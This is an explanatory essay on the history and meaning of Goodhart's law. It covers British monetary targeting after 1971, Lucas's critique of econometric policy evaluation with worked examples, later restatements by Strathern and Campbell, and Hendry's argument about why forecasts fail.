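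Howe's officials had warned him in May 1979 that nobody had found a relationship between M3 and money incomes that stayed stable through the 1970s. That October Goodhart saw a similar proposal by two economists, Terry Burns and Alan Budd, and drafted an angry letter to Budd, which he never sent. He objected to their confidence that they had found a stable demand-for-money function, and called their way of picking numbers "breath-taking in its irresponsibility". The letter is consistent with his support for Labour's targets. An annual target could discipline ministers without a reliable equation, but a plan to reduce inflation over several years through £M3 seemed to need one.

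Nigel Lawson, the minister who designed the strategy, relied more on confidence. If people believed that money growth would fall, they would expect lower inflation and settle for smaller increases in pay and prices. This made it important to hit the targets, but by the end of the summer £M3 was growing at an annual rate of 17%, even after adjustment for the corset.

The strategy called for higher interest rates, but Britain was in a deep recession and the pound was very strong. The government cut its main lending rate from 17% to 16% in July 1980, to 14% in November and to 12% in March 1981. Inflation fell anyway, from 21.9% in May 1980 to 12.6% the following March. Fforde thought that £M3 had been misleading. Companies kept borrowing from the banks during the recession, while households saved more, and the banks lent these savings to the companies. This increased £M3 but did not mean that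 inflation would rise later.

In 1982 the government replaced the single target with a higher range that covered three measures, one narrow and two broad. It revised the strategy further after Lawson became Chancellor in 1983. Hotson dates the end of published monetary targets to 1987, when the government began to keep the pound in line with the German mark instead.

### Targeting or deregulation?

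In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that by 1975 money-demand relationships had broken down in many countries, and that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. This would be strong evidence that targeting was to blame, but there was very little experience of published targets to discuss in Sydney that July. According to Hotson, West Germany published the first monetary target in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975. Britain's unpublished target of 1972 fits his account, but Goodhart may have combined what he knew in 1975 with what happened later.

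*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports that in 1985 an economist named Andersen compared the demand for several measures of money across a range of developed countries. In each country, the targeted measure behaved differently from the others. An oil shock or a recession affects every measure of money in a country, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of targeting from the general turmoil of the period.

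However, Goodhart says that central banks tended to target whichever measure had had the most stable relationship with incomes. Some of that stability was probably luck, so the relationship was likely to become less stable afterwards even if targeting had no effect. Targeted measures may also have differed from the others in how much interest-bearing money they contained, as they did in Britain.

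A further problem with the British record is that deregulation and targeting twice arrived together. The unpublished M3 target of 1972 came six months after the 1971 reform. Between October 1979 and June 1980 the government abolished exchange controls, launched the Medium-Term Financial Strategy and ended the corset. The years in between are of little help, because by 1976 there was no longer a stable relationship that targeting could break.

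Two pieces of evidence suggest that deregulation and financial innovation could have done much of the damage without targets. The disturbance Hacche pointed to in Canada's money measures followed a 1967 law, passed eight years before Canada published its first target. In Britain, according to Fforde, M1 was no more closely related to income than M3 was by 1982, although M1 had only just become part of the target.

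The Bank's trust in the equations helped to bring about the 1971 reform that broke them. As Fforde explains, research from the 1960s suggested that modest changes in interest rates could control M3, and that the Bank could therefore manage without ceilings on lending. The Bank was already keen to remove the ceilings, and the equations gave it another reason to do so.

The corset is better evidence that controlling a measure can change what it means, since lending moved out of the measured deposits while the scheme was in force and returned when it ended. But a published target for £M3 did not penalise banks for taking deposits, as the corset did, so it gave an individual bank no comparable reason to change its behaviour.

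## From a joke to a law: later restatements and the Lucas critique

Goodhart's sentence predicts that a regularity will tend to collapse once it is used for control, but doesn't explain why. The American economist Robert Lucas had already worked out an explanation in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper he presented in 1973 and published in 1976. He criticized the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Many of these models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

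### Lucas's argument

The models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is whatever the government sets, such as a tax rate, ε is a random shock, and θ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, an economist put a planned path for x into the model and calculated the results. This assumes that θ stays the same whatever the government does. But θ summarises people's decisions about saving, investing and setting prices, and these depend partly on what people expect the government to do. Lucas therefore wrote the system as two equations:

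xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

The first equation is the policy rule, where λ stands for the rule's settings and η for random departures from it. In the second equation, θ is now a function of λ, so changing the rule changes θ. A forecast that uses the old values of θ will be wrong even if the economist estimated them perfectly.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen to a money-demand equation. Suppose that money demand falls by 5% for each percentage point by which the competing interest rate, r, exceeds money's own rate. Suppose also that banks pay depositors a fraction λ of r. Then

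log M = constant − 0.05(r − λr) = constant − 0.05(1 − λ)r

An economist who compares only M and r will estimate the whole product, 0.05(1 − λ). If a cartel holds λ at 0.6, the estimate is 0.02, and the economist correctly predicts that a 3-point rise in r will cut money demand by about 6%. If the authorities then abolish the cartel and competition pushes λ up to 1, the same rise has no effect on money demand. Depositors' preferences haven't changed, and they would still respond to a gap between the two rates if there were one.

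The old data cannot support adding the own rate to the equation. As long as banks always pay 60% of the market rate, a 5% response to the gap between the two rates fits the figures as well as a 2% response to the market rate alone. Hacche may have met this problem when he found no significant own-rate effect in data from before 1971. Only theory, here the idea that savers compare returns, gives a reason to choose the response to the gap.

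The depositors in this example react only to today's interest rates, whereas Lucas's own examples depend on expectations. In his account of inflation and output, sellers see the price of their own product before they know what is happening to prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand and produces more:

output = normal output + k(inflation − expected inflation)

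If inflation averages 2% for many years, the data will show higher output whenever inflation is above 2%, which looks like a trade-off the government could use. But if the government holds inflation at 6%, sellers will come to expect 6%, and output will return to normal.

Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment shows how large the errors could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by treating each change as permanent. A credit meant to fight a recession is temporary by design, so that firms hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

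1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is now the firm's cost of capital and δ is the yearly rate at which equipment wears out. The probability that the government introduces the credit next year if there is none now is q, and the probability that it keeps an existing credit is p. Lucas set r at 0.14 and δ at 0.15. A credit that firms never expected but believe to be permanent (q = 0, p = 1) gives 0.29. A credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0) gives 1.31, which is 4.5 times as large.

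Lucas proposed comparing rules instead of single decisions, and estimating how θ depends on λ. This requires the public to know the rule. If the government changes policy without an announced pattern, people find out gradually and respond unpredictably. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". The British government did the opposite in 1972, when it adopted a 20% target for M3 without publishing it.

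### How Goodhart's law differs

Central Banking's profile of Goodhart, *Lifetime achievement*, suggests that his law came before the Lucas critique. It was published first, but the most recent dated item in Lucas's bibliography is from June 1973, two years before the Sydney conference. Lucas himself wrote that almost everything in his essay was implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight. Goodhart and Crockett's 1970 warning about changing "the rules of the game" belongs to the same line of thought. So does Goodhart's statement, quoted by Steele, that past relationships depended on the authorities' policy aims and carried "no guarantee of their exact continuation" under different ones.

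Under the Lucas critique, any change in the rules people face can alter an estimated relationship, whether or not a government is trying to use it. The end of the British banks' cartel would be enough, even without a target for M3. Goodhart's law requires someone to put pressure on the relationship for control purposes, so it is harder to apply to the failure of 1972, when deregulation and an unpublished target came within months of each other.

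Lucas also thought that a model could forecast well and still be useless for choosing between policies. Forecasters regularly re-estimated their equations and adjusted the constants when recent predictions had been too high or too low, so their models could follow the economy for a few quarters even while θ drifted. Goodhart's "collapse" was more visible because the Bank's M3 equation failed at short-term forecasting, where Lucas expected such models to succeed.

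Steele finds Goodhart's law "somewhat more pessimistic" than the Lucas critique because Lucas offers economists a remedy, which is to build models that include the likely reactions of rational people to a new policy. Steele suspects that Goodhart overstated his case for effect. Steele is right that the law includes no remedy, but Lucas's claims are stronger where no remedy applies. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse, while Lucas held that simulations with the existing models could "in principle" give no useful information about alternative policies, and that no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

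Goodhart compares his law with the Lucas critique in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, which was online by July 2018 and so probably comes from the first edition of Edward Elgar's encyclopedia of central banking. The second edition, published in 2025, also has an entry by him under that title. He calls the 1975 remark a "humorous, throwaway line" and says that, unlike the Lucas critique, it rested on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. He had not expected anyone to use it seriously. He thinks it spread because it was simpler than Lucas's version.

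In the same entry, Goodhart says that the law contains the core of the Lucas critique, which he describes as the people being controlled changing their behaviour because they now have a reason to meet the target. Lucas's argument is slightly different. The firms in Lucas's tax example do not care whether the government meets its goals, and they change their plans because a temporary credit makes it profitable to invest now. The British company treasurers who bought certificates of deposit in 1972 did not know that there was a target for M3. Goodhart's description better fits the corset, which gave banks a direct reason to keep their deposits below a threshold.

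He also argues that the law is more general than the Lucas critique, because it covers the authorities too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures. Lucas treated the policy rule as given and studied only how the public responds. The corset illustrates Goodhart's point, because its designers kept it in force knowing that its effect on the £M3 figures was cosmetic.

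### From monetary targets to university audits

Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen gave the joke a full academic treatment at a conference in Goodhart's honour in London in November 2001. Their paper, on the law's origins, meaning and implications for monetary policy, became a chapter of *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice* (2003). Goodhart wrote in his entry that the chapter "dignified" the law. By then the law was already better known outside economics, in a different form.

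Keith Hoskin applied the law to the study of accountability in a 1996 book chapter, which also traces how that word acquired its modern meaning. According to McIntyre, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern followed him in a 1997 article about audit in British universities. Her version is now the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The glossary entry *Goodhart's law*, from the open-research group FORRT, places the sentence in a discussion of examination performance.

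*A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* describes two official assessments that British universities faced at the time. The Teaching Quality Assessment reviewed how each department organised its teaching and examining, rather than what its students knew. The Research Assessment Exercise rated departments' research. A department could seek a good rating by improving its teaching or by improving the procedures and paperwork that assessors looked at.

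Strathern's wording leaves out the "statistical regularity", which was a relationship between several things. In 1972, M3's relationship with incomes and interest rates failed, but M3 did not become a bad measure of deposits and currency. Her sentence is about a single indicator that stands for something harder to observe, such as the quality of teaching, and about people who know that others are judging them by it. It also drops "tend to", so one measure that remains good after becoming a target is enough to refute it.

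These changes bring the law close to a principle of the social scientist Donald Campbell, which *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* also quotes. Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts what it is supposed to monitor. The same post gives the example of a hospital that promises surgery within six months. As the deadline approaches, the surgical department sends patients back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarts the six-month wait. The waiting-time figures look excellent, although the patients have not had their operations. Campbell's principle and Strathern's sentence both describe this well. Goodhart's original fits less well, unless the regularity is taken to be the past link between recorded and actual waiting times.

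Some later versions leave out even the target. The FORRT glossary defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and McIntyre compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the ground that measurement usually disturbs a system. But the Bank was already measuring M3 in the 1960s, and the figures from then do not show that measurement alone disturbed M3. Goodhart attributed the damage to pressure "for control purposes".

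Monetary economists have mostly kept the law closer to its origin. *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, a blog post by the economist Scott Sumner, calls it "sort of a humorous riff on the Lucas Critique" and applies it to intermediate targets, whose relationship with the real goal breaks down once the central bank adopts them. On this reading, a central bank that targets inflation directly is safer, because inflation is the goal itself. The law might still affect the indicators the bank uses to forecast inflation.

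Reinhart and Reinhart (2018) nevertheless cite central banks that struggled to raise inflation to their targets as new confirmations of the law. To confirm it, one would have to identify a relationship that the central banks relied on and show that it weakened because they relied on it. A missed target alone does not show this. Goodhart (2006) asked whether the law helps to explain the euro area's inflation record and the criticism of the European Central Bank's strategy. The London School of Economics also lists a 2023 article on the law and machine learning that he wrote with Christopher Hennessy. In an interview reported in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart said that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

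### Is the law literally true?

The blog post *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* calls the original sentence "obviously false" and gives two counterexamples. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and this relationship still holds even though governments have used it for control by requiring food workers to wash their hands and teaching children to do so. Similarly, people drive less when petrol becomes more expensive, even when the government raises the price with a tax.

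Steele answers the first example by pointing out that the law concerns regularities that rest on institutions. Washing removes germs whatever a person's reason for washing, so no change of policy can undo the effect. But the link between M3 and interest rates depended on what banks chose to pay and where depositors chose to put their money, and both could change.

This reply does not account for the petrol tax, because driving is also a choice. The tax seems to differ because it raises the price drivers pay, which they care about and cannot easily avoid. Even so, the size of their response may change. By Lucas's reasoning, drivers who expect a tax to last have more reason to buy a smaller car than drivers who think a price rise will soon pass. An economist who used ordinary price movements to predict the tax's effect could therefore badly misjudge its size, even after getting the direction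 right.

Goodhart's wording leaves open which regularities will fail. Steele's restriction helps, though almost everything in economics depends on institutions to some degree. To predict whether a particular relationship will survive a new policy, one has to ask what produces it and what the policy will change, which is the kind of analysis Lucas proposed.

The same post accepts another version of the law, in which financial assets become unreliable indicators of economic trends once a government tries to regulate them. This could happen without any change in behaviour, through what economists call Milton Friedman's thermostat. A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days, which keeps the room at a steady temperature. Someone who looked only at the records would find no correlation between fuel and room temperature, and might conclude that the furnace had no effect. Similarly,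 if a central bank adjusted the money supply so well that inflation never moved, the data would show no relationship between the two, even though the money supply was controlling inflation. The thermostat cannot explain what happened in Britain in 1972 and 1973, because the authorities were not controlling M3 successfully and inflation was not steady.

### Whether the Lucas critique explains failed forecasts

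Lucas's logic is widely accepted, but economists disagree about how often it matters in practice. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argues that it is usually not the reason forecasts fail. A simplified version of his system is

yₜ − m = b(yₜ₋₁ − m) + εₜ

where m is the level to which y tends to return and b determines how quickly it does so. If b changes, forecasts will be too high on some occasions and too low on others, and the errors will roughly cancel out. If m changes, forecasts will keep missing in the same direction. Hendry concludes that large, systematic failures come from unexpected shifts in averages like m. The Lucas critique is about changes in how people react, which are more like changes in b.

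He tested how easily economists could detect a change of the second kind. In a simulated economy with two variables and 120 periods, he switched three of the four reaction coefficients from negative to positive halfway through and left the averages unchanged. Across 1,000 runs, standard statistical tests detected this drastic change less than 25% of the time.

Hendry also doubts that people form expectations as Lucas supposed. They would have to know at every moment how every piece of information bears on the future, in an economy whose structure shifts without warning. He thinks sensible people would use simple forecasting rules that recover quickly after a shock, such as assuming that recent inflation will continue. If they kept the same rule when policy changed, their behaviour would not shift in the way the critique predicts.

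Hendry cites Ericsson and Irons (1995), *The Lucas critique in practice: theory without measurement*, as part of a growing body of evidence that the critique's effects are absent in practice. One test for these effects is to find a period when a policy variable, such as the interest rate, began to behave differently, and check whether the coefficients in the equation for people's responses stayed the same. The British money-demand equations that stayed constant over more than a century of changing policy are evidence of this kind.

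Hendry's simulation makes such evidence less convincing, however. If tests usually miss even a drastic change in people's reactions, failing to find one does not show that none occurred. Hendry points out that the coefficients whose changes are hard to detect are the ones that matter for policy. A model could therefore pass the usual tests, forecast well and still give bad advice about a new policy, which was Lucas's original complaint.

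The Bank's M3 equation failed in the way Hendry describes, since all its significant errors were underpredictions. But a change in the rules can cause a shift in averages. In the invented example, suppose the market rate is 8% and banks under the cartel pay 4.8%. The 3.2-point gap holds money demand down. When competition closes the gap, money demand rises by roughly a sixth, even though the market rate has not moved. An equation that includes only the market rate will then predict too little money in every quarter. Hendry's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Lucas's emphasis on expectations than to the broader claim that new rules can make old equations fail.
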